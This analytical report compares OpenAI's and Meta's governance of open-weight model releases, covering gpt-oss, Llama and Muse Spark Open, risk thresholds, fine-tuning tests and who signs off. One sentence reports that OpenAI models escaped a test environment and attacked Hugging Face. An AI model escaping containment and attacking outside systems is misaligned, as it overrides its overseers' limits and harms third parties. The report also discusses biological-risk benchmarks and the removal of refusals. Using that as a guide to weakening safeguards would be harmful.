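| Meta's high rating, 2025 | Existing resources, including AI models in uplift studies | Measured uplift shrinks |
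| Meta's high rating, 2026 | For hacking, the world without frontier AI | The hacking baseline stays the same |

If developers only compared a model with current models, they could release one that helps novices make a known biological weapon, as long as another public model helped novices equally well. OpenAI's High threshold would not permit this without adequate safeguards. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used the comparison in addition to the threshold, so the comparison could only have added a reason to withhold the model. OpenAI does not say whether failing the comparison would have stopped the release. Mowshowitz thinks using both tests is the right rule, but only if failing either one would have stopped the release.

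Under Meta's current policy, meeting the "uniquely enable" test is still one way a model can be rated critical. An equally capable public model could therefore lower a new model's rating from critical to high. That would make little difference to a release, because either rating requires Meta to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before releasing the model.

### How small steps can add up

Small increases in marginal risk can add up over many releases without any developer having to justify the total. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on tolerable risk and then judge marginal risk against it.

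Suppose the best open model scores 20% on a test, and each new release beats the last by four points, about the lead SecureBio measured over R1. After five releases, the best score has doubled to 40%, though each developer can accurately describe its own step as small. The fifth release would be the first to exceed a fixed limit of 36.4%, the expert score OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench.

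Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI share this concern. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical without any clear jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Mowshowitz thinks gpt-oss fits the pattern. In his view, OpenAI released a better model because it was not too much better than the existing ones, "and that process can then repeat". Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 had raised the baseline before gpt-oss came out, and gpt-oss became part of the baseline for later models.

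One argument is that withholding a model achieves little once equally capable models are public. Tse and colleagues accept that a release adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. David Manheim, who generally opposes opening the weights of frontier models, thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be much more useful to attackers than models already available without monitoring. Mowshowitz, who quotes Manheim, also grants that a model that only matches an existing danger does not make matters much worse. He adds that a rule against any improvement over existing open models would have to be a norm that other developers followed too.

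The gpt-oss results only partly support this reply. Other open models roughly equaled gpt-oss on long-form questions and tacit knowledge, but none that OpenAI tested matched it on TroubleshootingBench. The reply is also stronger when the comparable models are open, because releasing an open model that only matches a hosted one, such as o3, can still add risk. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what attackers might get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Attackers who used these methods would still risk detection, which they could avoid by running gpt-oss on their own computers.

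The reply also assumes that releasing one model does not speed up the next. Mowshowitz disputes this. He accepts much of OpenAI's marginal-risk argument but considers the release of gpt-oss a huge mistake. He expected Chinese developers to train their own models on its outputs and learn from OpenAI's methods. If he is right, a release can raise the baseline by helping competitors improve, and comparing test scores on the day of release will miss this. Tse and colleagues also argue that such a comparison cannot determine how much harm a release will cause, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. They recommend "delta evaluation triggers", presumably changes in capability large enough to require new tests. A developer would have to measure those changes from a fixed starting point to catch a series of small steps.

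The other reply is that absolute thresholds still apply, however many similar models are public. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is a fixed limit, and the company had applied it to ChatGPT Agent only 19 days before releasing gpt-oss. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI treated the product as High as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

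It is uncertain how far below the limit gpt-oss was. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biological tests but saw about a 25% chance that people would later conclude gpt-oss had reached the High threshold. Greenblatt still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance. The risk of such a misjudgment matters more for open weights than for ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI could add safeguards to the hosted product later.

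OpenAI's threshold also applies only to OpenAI, and the company may adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a High model first. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the other model had reached High, which would probably require the kind of fine-tuning that it did not do on Kimi K2 or Qwen 3. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer, which would be much harder with open weights than with a hosted model, since users could remove the refusals from both models.

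## Who decides at OpenAI: the gpt-oss release

GPT-2 was the first language model whose weights OpenAI held back over safety concerns. In February 2019, the company released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release let OpenAI see how people used each version before it released a more capable one.

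After that, OpenAI kept the weights of its main language models private and sold access to the models. It had considered becoming less open before GPT-2. In a January 2016 email, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to share less as the organisation got closer to building powerful AI. OpenAI published the email in 2024, after another co-founder, Elon Musk, sued the company. The email helps explain why OpenAI became less open, but not why it returned to open weights in 2025.

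### The chain of authority

In 2019, OpenAI had no standing body to review such decisions. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, traces the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to the first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, was in force when OpenAI released gpt-oss. It divides authority over a release among four bodies:

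| Body | Who belongs to it | Powers over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Members and a chair appointed by OpenAI's leadership | Reviews the evidence, judges the level of capability and residual risk, makes a recommendation |
| OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the final decision |
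| Safety and Security Committee | Members of the board | Sees how the process works, can review decisions and demand reports |
| Board of directors | All directors | Can reverse a decision or order a different course |

SAG members serve one-year terms, and the leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI does not name them in the framework, where it describes the SAG as a cross-functional group of company leaders, but in its announcement of the same policy it calls them "internal safety leaders". Outsiders therefore can't tell how many members come from product or commercial teams. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so some members may have disagreed with a conclusion that OpenAI attributes to the SAG.

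If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG can decide that first. It then reads the Capabilities Report and can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for slower and more thorough testing. It may also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence, though the framework does not require this.

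If a model reaches High, the SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the leadership then decides whether to accept the residual risk. If the SAG finds that the model is below High, OpenAI skips this second round and doesn't need a Safeguards Report. The capability finding is therefore usually the decisive step for an open-weight model, since few safeguards would still work after publication.

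The SAG cannot block a release, because the leadership can reject its advice or decide without its participation. OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster", which suggests that the rule is meant to stop the SAG from delaying a launch by failing to reach a conclusion. But as worded, the rule would also let a chief executive go ahead before the group had met.

OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, unless the material is highly sensitive, and can report suspected violations of the policy.

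### The board and the attorneys general

Under the framework, the board can reverse a decision, while the Safety and Security Committee reviews and asks questions on the board's behalf. Reversing a decision to release open weights is useful only before publication, but the framework does not require the leadership to notify the committee in advance or to wait between approving a release and carrying it out.

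OpenAI had described a stronger role for the committee in September 2024, when it made the committee an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The company said that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. If OpenAI followed this procedure and counted gpt-oss as a major release, the committee would have heard about the tests before August 2025.

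The committee gained firmer powers after gpt-oss came out. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Because a non-profit controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the change. On 28 October 2025, both announced that they would not object and set out what OpenAI had promised in return.

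According to the statement from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee remains part of the non-profit's board, and its chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company. On safety and security matters, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

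OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by saying that it was below the High threshold. Under the new terms, the committee could stop a similar release without disputing the SAG's finding. It could decide, for example, that a series of releases was raising the overall risk too much, even though each model was below the threshold. But OpenAI made these commitments twelve weeks after it released gpt-oss, so they did not apply to that decision. They also allow the committee to intervene but do not require it to examine every release.

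### Changes to the framework in 2026

OpenAI has since added to the Preparedness Framework and promised to revise it. When it introduced the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The company also found early signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be its first to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the original framework obsolete for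 systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's post is milder and calls for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version.

The revision does not seem to have appeared yet. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, rates Astra as Critical and links to OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI could not release a model with that rating the way it released gpt-oss, because it could no longer argue that the model was too weak to need safeguards.

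The status of the staff who supply the SAG with evidence is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides describe specialists who are each responsible for one subject, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team.

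The change could affect the next open-weight release. A fine-tuning study like the one for gpt-oss covers several fields, and someone has to decide how much effort each gets. Jain, to whom all the specialists report, could make that decision, but OpenAI has not explained how the arrangement works in practice.

### From announcement to publication

The chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled a change of direction in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's open-weight R1 attracted worldwide attention. Answering questions on Reddit, he wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new approach was not its highest priority.

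On 31 March, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2, in the coming months. He promised to evaluate it under the Preparedness Framework, like any other model, and to do extra work because people would modify it after release. This announcement came more than four months before the model card. OpenAI could still have cancelled the release if the tests went badly, but the announcement made that harder.

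OpenAI then postponed the release twice, for different reasons. On 10 June, Altman wrote that the model would come later in the summer. He said the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time, and he did not mention safety.

On 11 July, a week before the planned launch, Altman announced that OpenAI needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public and that the company was new to this kind of release. heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* also says the release was postponed indefinitely because Altman wanted further tests. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, wrote that its capabilities were phenomenal but that the company had a high bar for an open model. He wanted time to make sure they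 could be proud of it in every respect, which could include quality as well as safety.

Neither of them explained who had asked for the delay. The SAG may have requested more evidence, as the framework allows, or Altman or the researchers may have decided that the testing was inadequate. If the SAG's request delayed a launch that the chief executive had already scheduled, that would be good evidence that the SAG has real influence, but OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

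OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was stronger in August than it would have been in mid-July, partly because two competitors released models during the delay. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the day Altman postponed gpt-oss for the second time, and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking later in July. Both models strengthened OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss added little to existing open models.

OpenAI also added tests and training data after outside experts recommended them, but it doesn't say when. This work may have been part of the additional testing that Altman mentioned, or OpenAI may have finished it before July.

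Sometime before publication, the SAG concluded that gpt-oss-120b was below High even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI published both sizes of the model on 5 August 2025, 25 days after the second postponement. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as wanting to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" and hoping that the release would enable new kinds of research. According to heise, he also spoke of giving the world an open set of AI tools made in the United States and based on democratic values, which heise interprets as an allusion to the popular Chinese models.

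In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with weaker versions and watching how people used them. It released gpt-oss all at once, after simulating misuse. Simulation is faster and exposes nobody to the model during testing, but a staged release can also reveal uses that nobody had thought of.

### What the public record leaves open

The model card's statement about the SAG applies only to gpt-oss-120b, and only to two fields, biology/chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI writes "we" and does not mention the SAG when it reports that the unmodified model is below its indicative thresholds in all three fields, the third being AI self-improvement, or that the release would not significantly advance open models in biology. The SAG may have endorsed those judgements too, but the card does not show that it did.

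The card also contains no SAG finding on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI did not put through malicious fine-tuning. The smaller model is weaker on most benchmarks, so the result for the larger one probably applies to it too, but it runs on much cheaper hardware, with as little as 16 GB of memory.

OpenAI reports the SAG's conclusion about the model's capability but not whether the group recommended releasing it. Under the framework, the SAG may recommend no further action on a model below High. But it could have found the model to be below High and still advised waiting, for instance because of the gradual build-up of risk that OpenAI's researchers warned about.

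**Final approval.** Under the framework, either Altman or someone he designated must have made the final decision. The model card does not identify the person. It lists Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among more than a hundred contributors in alphabetical order, which shows only that they were involved in some way. Altman is the most likely candidate because his posts about the delays show that he spoke for the company on the timing, but a chief executive can announce a decision that a deputy has made.

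OpenAI does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee in the model card. Under the framework, the committee could review the decision but did not have to. The company's 2024 announcement makes a briefing plausible, though it could have been a few minutes on the test results or a long discussion of whether OpenAI should publish weights at all.

The card records no objection from anyone in the SAG or elsewhere in the company. This is weak evidence of agreement, since companies rarely publish internal objections and the chair can settle a disagreement within the group. Altman said on Reddit in January 2025 that some colleagues did not share his view of open source. They may have been worried about safety, revenue or competitors, and they may have changed their minds by August.

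In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for a deployment decision, but not the names of approvers, the SAG's advice or the board's involvement, so leaving these details out did not break its own policy. If OpenAI kept the internal records that the framework calls for, they should at least contain the SAG's decision and reasons.

Outsiders have confirmed only parts of the work before the decision. Independent experts reviewed the fine-tuning method and one organisation tested the model, but OpenAI does not say that any of them took part in the SAG's deliberations or the final approval. The public has only OpenAI's account of what happened after the testing.

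### Later open-weight releases

OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on 29 October 2025, the day after the attorneys general announced their terms. It made them by further training the two gpt-oss models to sort content according to a written policy. A website could, for example, give one of them its rules on harassment and have it label users' posts.

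OpenAI's process for releasing gpt-oss-safeguard was lighter than for gpt-oss. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reasons that OpenAI's earlier worst-case study also applied to the new models because the company had trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data. The paper reports no new malicious fine-tuning and does not mention the SAG. This lighter process is consistent with the framework, under which a model derived from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability.

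The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Attackers could already download gpt-oss, so the new models would help them only if the extra training had made the models better at something dangerous. OpenAI found that the new models scored about the same as gpt-oss on a multilingual test of general knowledge, which suggests no large jump in ability. But that test does not measure the ability to diagnose a failed experiment, on which OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss had largely depended. Training a model to reason carefully through a written policy might conceivably have improved that ability. Repeating one or two of the biology tests would have been an easy way to check.

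OpenAI tested how the new models behaved as chatbots, a use it advises against. On a set of difficult conversations, the larger model gave safe answers to 83% of requests for self-harm instructions, compared with 91% for gpt-oss-120b. The smaller one gave safe answers to 66% of requests about violent wrongdoing, down from 74%. Scores in some other categories rose. OpenAI called the declines minor and released the models. That decision was easier to defend than releasing a general-purpose chatbot with similar declines, although anyone can use the weights as a chatbot.

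In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a much smaller open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. It has 1.5 billion parameters, about as many as the largest GPT-2, but it only labels the text it is given and does not generate any. OpenAI mentions neither the SAG nor the Preparedness Framework in its announcement. There was little reason for a SAG review, because the framework covers only models with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and a model that cannot answer questions has almost no chance of reaching one.

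Neither release required OpenAI to decide again whether to publish the weights of a more capable general-purpose model. OpenAI's list of releases from late September to early November 2026 includes GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and the company does not describe either as open-weight. If OpenAI plans to publish a stronger model's weights, the Safety and Security Committee will have explicit power to halt the release, which it did not have under the framework in force in August 2025.

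## Who decides at Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta's current policy leaves the final decision on a release to the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, or to a director who works under him. Its governance rules give the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, no role, whereas OpenAI's policy leaves the final decision to its chief executive or a delegate. When Meta's rules were written in April 2026, the company had already published four generations of Llama models, and Zuckerberg had been the main public advocate of publishing them.

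### The Llama releases

Meta announced the first model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applicants case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get them. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how the company had assessed the risks before the release. The senators held him responsible, but their letter does not show who at Meta had approved the plan for a limited release.

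Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and this time Meta offered the weights to businesses as well as researchers, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Zuckerberg announced the release himself, arguing that openness would speed up innovation and improve safety because more people could find and fix problems. Meta's paper on the model reports that more than 350 people took part in red-teaming, including contractors and outside vendors. This testing was substantial, but it doesn't show who weighed the results or what result would have stopped the release.

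Zuckerberg explained his criteria more fully to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 18 April 2024, the day the first Llama 3 models came out. He said he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built, and that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed in some way that made publishing it irresponsible. When Patel asked whether he would give away a future model that cost $10 billion to train, he said yes, as long as it was helping Meta.

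In a public letter accompanying Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained why openness served Meta's interests. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, and selling access to models was not its business, so giving them away cost it little revenue. The second reason has since weakened. *Muse Wonder* (2026) announces Meta's most capable model so far, which is available through an API and to subscribers of the company's coding product, Muse Code.

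Llama 4 came out in April 2025 in two sizes, while a much larger version, Behemoth, was still in training. That July, The New York Times reported that Wang and other members of Meta's new AI lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The newspaper said this change would have needed Zuckerberg's approval. Meta replied that its position on open source had not changed. The report relied on unnamed sources and concerned a plan Meta had not adopted, but it is more direct evidence of who had the final say than the announcements are. According to court records, a dispute about Llama's training data also went up to Zuckerberg.

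Zuckerberg had the final say, but he could still be misinformed about a model. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged Llama 4's benchmark results a little. He said that Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in the people involved. LeCun was talking about tests of general ability, not safety, but an executive who approves a release depends on subordinates for both kinds of result.

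Zuckerberg therefore seems to have set the policy of publishing Llama weights, and he probably could have stopped any of the releases. It is much less certain whether he looked at the safety evidence for each one, or left that to others and approved the launch.

### The first framework and the Code World Model

Meta first published a policy on its release process in February 2025, two months before it released Llama 4. At a summit in Seoul the previous year, Meta and other companies had promised to publish such a document. The policy, called the Frontier AI Framework, divided the process into three stages.

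In the planning stage, staff described the model they intended to build, chose comparable models and worked out how someone might use it to cause a catastrophe. They then evaluated the model and added safeguards. In the last stage, Meta assessed the residual risk. Research and product teams reviewed the assessment, along with reviewers from other disciplines if necessary. A leadership team could then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release.

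In the policy, Meta did not identify the members of the leadership team. It wrote only that a centralised review process would involve "senior decision-makers" throughout a model's development and release. Zuckerberg could have been one of them, or the group could have consisted of vice-presidents from the research and product divisions. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the right people had approved a model.

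The framework was firmer about what those people could decide. Meta promised that it "will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk. In the corresponding sentence of the 2026 version, Meta promises only to take the measures listed in a table, so any duty to stop now depends on that table.

Meta applied the first framework to the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that its research lab FAIR released in September 2025. Meta trained it partly on records of what happens inside running programs, so that it could predict the effects of code as well as write it. Meta released the weights under a non-commercial research licence and published a preparedness report. Staff had tested the model in the framework's areas of catastrophic risk and looked for misaligned behaviour. They concluded that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already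 present in the AI ecosystem, and Meta gave this as its reason for releasing the weights.

This is a judgement of marginal risk. It fitted the first framework well, because that version covered only catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools. It is a limited precedent for larger models, because a 32-billion-parameter research model was unlikely to be more dangerous than the strongest open models of late 2025. The leadership team therefore did not have to choose between openness and a serious risk.

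### The two officers in the 2026 framework

Meta already had a Chief AI Officer when the Code World Model came out. McKay, in *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang*, describes an internal memo in which Zuckerberg put all of the company's AI teams into a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, that reported directly to him. He made Wang, the founder of Scale AI, Chief AI Officer. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data.

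Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published in April on the day Muse Spark launched, introduced the second version of the framework, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new version keeps the three stages but renames "plan" to "anticipate". The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now make the main decisions, although the unnamed senior decision-makers still have a role. The director is probably Summer Yue, whom the press has described as the lab's director of alignment and who is the contact for Meta's report on Muse Spark.

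The table sets out the powers that Meta describes in the framework.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Risk rating before safeguards | The Chief AI Officer and the Director |
| Asking for more tests or safeguards | Either officer |
| Approving deployment, in the passage on decisions | Either officer |
| Approving deployment, in the passage on accountability | The Chief AI Officer |
| Company-wide risk review before any launch | Not named |
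| Oversight of product and regulatory compliance | The board of directors |

The two passages on approval are inconsistent. In the first, Meta writes that the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director will decide whether to approve a model. In the second, the Director is responsible for carrying out the risk process and the resulting deployments, but the Chief AI Officer must approve deployment.

The first passage refers readers to the second for more information, which suggests that the second states the rule more fully. If so, the Director can delay a release by asking for more tests but cannot authorise one alone. Alternatively, Wang may be able to give general approval and leave decisions on individual models to the Director. That would be sensible for small updates to a hosted model, which Meta can withdraw. But it would also allow Meta to release a model's weights, which is irreversible, without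 a specific decision by its most senior AI executive.

Wang can approve a release without the Director's agreement under either passage. The Director's main protection against being overruled is that the two officers assign the risk rating together, but the framework's governance rules do not cover what happens if they disagree. The joint rating also covers only the risk before safeguards. For open weights, the more contentious question is often whether the safeguards have reduced a high risk to moderate or lower, and Meta does not require both officers to agree on that. Wang could therefore conclude that the safeguards were good enough even if the Director had insisted on a high rating.

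The policy provides few checks above the two officers that could stop a release. Meta's board "provides oversight" of compliance but has no stated power over individual models, whereas OpenAI's board can reverse a decision under that company's framework. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. Those reports will go to an internal governance team and the same two officers.

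These rules don't mention Zuckerberg, but the whole lab reports to him, and he could presumably tell Wang not to release a model or press him to release one. If the company followed its policy, though, Wang or the Director would still have to make the decision, and do so after the risk assessment.

### Why Muse Spark launched closed

Muse Spark, the first model from the new lab, launched on 8 April 2026 in Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama. Although Muse Spark was proprietary, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

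His caution about the most capable models went back to the previous summer, when he published a paper on the future of superintelligence. The Decoder took the paper as a sign that, unlike in the Llama years, Meta did not plan to release its most advanced AI, and Muse Spark was consistent with that interpretation.

The risk assessment also gave Meta a safety reason not to release the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta's staff could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack if it had no safeguards. They were concerned partly because it performed well above expert baselines in biology knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI had judged gpt-oss to be below its own High threshold largely because that model was poor at working out why an experiment had failed.

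Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower after adding three kinds of safeguard. The model refuses dangerous requests, other systems detect and deter people who keep making them, and Meta monitors users' behaviour over longer periods for signs of an attacker. Only the refusals could carry over to downloaded weights. Meta measured its main refusal scores in this area, such as 98% on BioTIER, on the complete Meta AI system, so the scores include the effect of protections that someone running the weights alone would not have.

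Meta limited the assessment in two other ways that would matter for an open release. It did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help highly skilled groups develop new biological weapons. Meta considered that risk less relevant to a model available only through its own product, but wrote that the model might present similar risks in that area.

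According to the report, the two officers were the "key decision-makers" on the risk ratings. They consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with agreement on the scope of deployment and sign-off on the ratings. In its account, Meta does not say which officer gave the final approval to launch, so the case doesn't settle how the two passages in the framework fit together.

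Before the full launch, Meta gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of its users, with the chemical and biological safeguards already on. A company can't test open weights on a few users this way and then withdraw them.

In May, Wang said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open sourcing. The April report supports that conclusion, whatever his reasons were. The model's rating was high before safeguards, and most of the safeguards that lowered it depended on hosting, so publishing the model would have been difficult.

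The report also contains some evidence for the other side. Meta tested Muse Spark on "bottlenecks", real-world steps in acquiring, producing and using chemical or biological weapons, and compared it with three unnamed open models.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
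| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats, the same on operational execution and lower on chemical threats. If Meta had judged the release only by marginal risk, as it did with the Code World Model, it could have argued that Muse Spark added little in biology, though the argument would have been weaker for chemistry. Meta still rated Muse Spark high, as its new framework required. The other two models' low scores, including two zeros, may reflect refusals as well as a lack of ability, so they are less informative than model A's.

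Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July. In its assessment before safeguards, Meta could no longer rule out a high risk rating in cybersecurity either, whereas in April it had rated the original model moderate or lower in that area. It again concluded that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area.

### Zuckerberg's essay and Muse Glimmer

On 10 August 2026, Meta released an open-weight model and said more would follow soon. According to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Zuckerberg called on the United States to lower its barriers to open-source models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) also links the release to his long essay on AI.

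In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will have it. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path. He argues that people with powerful tools can check one another, much as competing institutions do.

If that is right, withholding weights also creates a safety risk, because it leaves the most capable systems with a few companies. The argument is stronger for some dangers than others. Wide access to a model that finds software flaws may help defenders as much as attackers. It is harder to see how wide access would stop a small group from making a biological weapon, since vaccines and treatments take much longer to produce than an attack might take.

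Under Meta's April 2026 framework, staff record a model's expected benefits at the start, but the company has promised to deploy a model rated high-risk only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The argument in Zuckerberg's essay could therefore explain why Meta wanted to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as it promised that month, but could not justify publishing them if the risk remained high.

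Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August, was a much easier case. It has 30 billion parameters, and according to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer*, Meta distilled it from Muse, training it to imitate the larger model. People can run it on their own hardware for coding, analysing documents and similar work, which is useful when the data is private. The Apache 2.0 licence lets them use and modify it commercially with few conditions.

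Meta's framework applies only to frontier AI, and Meta placed Glimmer outside that category, so the two officers did not have to rate or approve it under the framework. Meta's mandatory risk review for all new launches presumably still applied. Meta also voluntarily covered the framework's three risk areas. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

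Exempting small models is generally reasonable because testing each one as thoroughly as Muse Spark would take much effort for little benefit. Distilled models are a harder case because they can be much more capable than their size suggests. On one test of software tool use, Glimmer scored 75.5, while Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 scored 54.2. A definition of frontier AI based on size or computing power could therefore miss a small model that had learned a dangerous skill from a large one. Testing Glimmer was a sensible precaution, but the framework did not require it.

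### The release of Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at the beginning of September, before it had published the weights it had promised for an earlier version, and would not tell reporters whether it planned to open the new model too. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act does not cover frontier models. Publishing the weights would therefore not have exempted Meta from the Act's duties for the most capable models, so avoiding those duties is an unlikely motive for opening Muse Spark.

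Meta released the weights of version 1.2 on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. Meta advertises that it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. These are expensive for one person but affordable for a small organisation, so the cost of running the model is not much of a barrier to misuse. Retraining it would take much more computing power.

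The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Its "limited commercial terms" let many developers, though not all, use the model for free. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the release as a change of direction, which is only partly right for the Muse family because Zuckerberg had said in April that it would include open models. The reversal is clearer for Muse Spark itself, which Wang had called unsuitable for open release five months earlier.

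Meta's announcement does not mention Wang's statement or explain why the company's view had changed. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and does not give the model's risk rating before safeguards, which would be the most useful information for understanding the reversal.

Meta had been unable to rule out a high risk rating in two areas for version 1.1, which came before 1.2. New versions are usually at least as capable as the ones they replace, so 1.2 probably had a similar rating before safeguards. Meta would then have needed to show that the risk was moderate or lower even though users could modify the weights and Meta could not monitor what they did.

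The only change Meta describes is the additional safety training it gave the model before releasing the weights. If that training mainly taught the model to refuse more requests, fine-tuning could undo it. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge would be more relevant, though researchers have often restored such knowledge with further training. Meta's description is too general to tell which kind it used.

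Meta may also have run the tests it left out in April. Malicious fine-tuning might have shown that the model was less dangerous than the company had feared, much as OpenAI's study supported the release of gpt-oss. Meta had given a high rating in April partly because it could not rule out a serious risk, and better evidence could have removed that doubt without any change to the model. This would be the most reassuring explanation, but the announcement does not mention such tests.

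A third possibility is that the rules changed between the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta applied to Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, and the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which it applied to the open model. The announcement does not describe how the two frameworks differ, though it links the new name to a separate post about developing capable models responsibly. The change may be little more than a new name, or it may also affect the ratings, the treatment of comparable open models or who signs off. When Metarenamed the Frontier AI Framework the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, it also introduced new rules.

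If new tests lowered the rating, Meta changed its mind in October because of evidence about the model. If the rating fell because of new thresholds, the model may be as dangerous as before, and Meta became willing to accept more risk. The April framework would require Meta to update its preparedness report when moving from a closed to an open release, and a complete update would show which explanation is right.

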